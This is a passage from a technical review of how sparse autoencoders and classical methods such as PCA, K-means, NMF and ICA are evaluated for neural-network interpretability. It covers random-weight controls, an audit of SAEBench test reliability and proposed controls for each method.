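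Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a single-layer transformer, auto-interpretation scores separated the two well. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Their explanation is that words are sparse and already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find something extra in trained language models, and claim only that average auto-interpretation scores can't show it.

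Klindt and colleagues ran a similar check on K-means in an image model and found that clusters were easier to interpret than neurons even before the model was trained. They used a program to predict which of two pictures would activate a neuron or cluster, based on the pictures' average colour, visual similarity or class. Before training, colour predicted the responses of both neurons and clusters well. After training, class labels became better predictors.

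Training therefore changed what the clusters responded to, but it didn't create their advantage over neurons. That K-means clusters are rated higher than neurons is poor evidence that K-means has found learned features. The check compared only clusters and neurons, so it doesn't show whether K-means also outscored the SAE before training.

### Which benchmark scores hold up

Even a test that separates trained from random SAEs may be unable to rank trained ones. Chanin audited six SAEBench tests for this in three ways:

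1. Run each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed.
2. Save SAEs at different stages of training and check whether their scores improve.
3. Train 35 SAEs on artificial data and check whether the scores follow how well each SAE recovered the known features. This was impossible for auto-interpretation and RAVEL, which need real text.

The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 tasks instead of 5 data sets and fits the classifiers more carefully. With one latent, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs was large enough to trust. Standard sparse probing required a difference of 0.035.

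On the artificial data, probing accuracy also tracked the match between learned and true directions reasonably well. For features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the rank correlation between the two was mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. However, probing can be nearly perfect even when the directions are quite inaccurate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

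TPP and SCR failed. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. When they removed 10 latents, TPP had almost no correlation with the match to the true directions. SCR's correlation with that match was 0.65 when 10 latents were removed but −0.64 when 500 were. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

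Both tests passed the random control, with scores near zero for random weights, but they ranked trained SAEs less accurately than sparse probing did. Sparse probing gave random weights a much higher score. A test can therefore pass a random control without ranking trained dictionaries correctly, and vice versa.

Chanin then compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants clearly from chance. These were four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

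Given the audit's results, ICA's lead over SAEs on TPP in Liu and Han's study is weak evidence, but their finding that ICA is competitive at sparse probing is more credible. The audit also weakens the claim that frozen SAEs match trained ones at probing. Korznikov and colleagues report a gap of 0.03, which is smaller than the 0.035 needed to distinguish two single runs of that test. They averaged three runs, but their scores varied considerably, so the data can't establish that the two SAEs are equally good.

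Chanin tested only SAEs, so the audit doesn't show how well the same tests rank PCA or K-means against an SAE. A test that ranks SAEs correctly might still favour one kind of method, for example because it takes the best of many components or because negative weights cancel positive ones when it averages them.

### Controls for PCA, K-means, NMF and ICA

None of these language-model experiments ran the same controls on PCA, K-means, NMF or ICA. The closest is Klindt and colleagues' check on K-means, which used an image model. Kozaczuk and colleagues compared all four methods with the soft-frozen SAE and 300 random directions, but only on synthetic data, and they didn't make random versions of the classical methods. Cunningham and colleagues rated random directions alongside PCA, ICA and SAEs. This gives a common baseline but doesn't show how much of each method's score comes from its width,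 its sparsity or the way it prepares the data.

Each method would need a control that keeps everything except the step it is supposed to learn:

| Method | Possible random control | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | rotate the chosen components at random within the space they span | whether the individual axes matter, since reconstruction stays the same |
| ICA | keep the whitening but use a random rotation | the benefit of searching for non-Gaussian directions |
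| K-means | use randomly chosen activations as centroids | the benefit of moving the centroids |
| NMF and semi-NMF | fix the components to randomly chosen activations and fit only the codes | the benefit of learning the components |

Some of these controls may be hard to beat. In the captioning model of Parekh and colleagues, the longest activation vectors, which require no learning, worked almost as well as K-means centroids.

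An adequate comparison would run every method and its control on activations from the trained network and from a copy with random weights. The methods should have the same width where possible and the same L0, and each should be run several times. At least one test should depend on the components' directions as well as the codes, because probing and auto-interpretation can't detect a shuffled decoder. For language models, it would also help to report how many different tokens activate each component, because a method could get a high rating just by detecting single words.

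The results should include each method's improvement over its own control. Suppose an SAE scores 0.80 and its control 0.77, while ICA scores 0.78 and its control 0.65. The SAE scores higher, but learning adds only 0.03 to its score, compared with 0.13 for ICA. Someone who only needs a good detector might still choose the SAE, but ICA's result is better evidence that the method has found learned structure. Korznikov and colleagues also recommend examining the gap on each test separately rather than giving a method a single pass or fail.

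Training time is a bigger obstacle to running controls for SAEs than for the older methods. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so adding all three controls takes another day and a half for every setting and seed. A random rotation for PCA or ICA requires no training.
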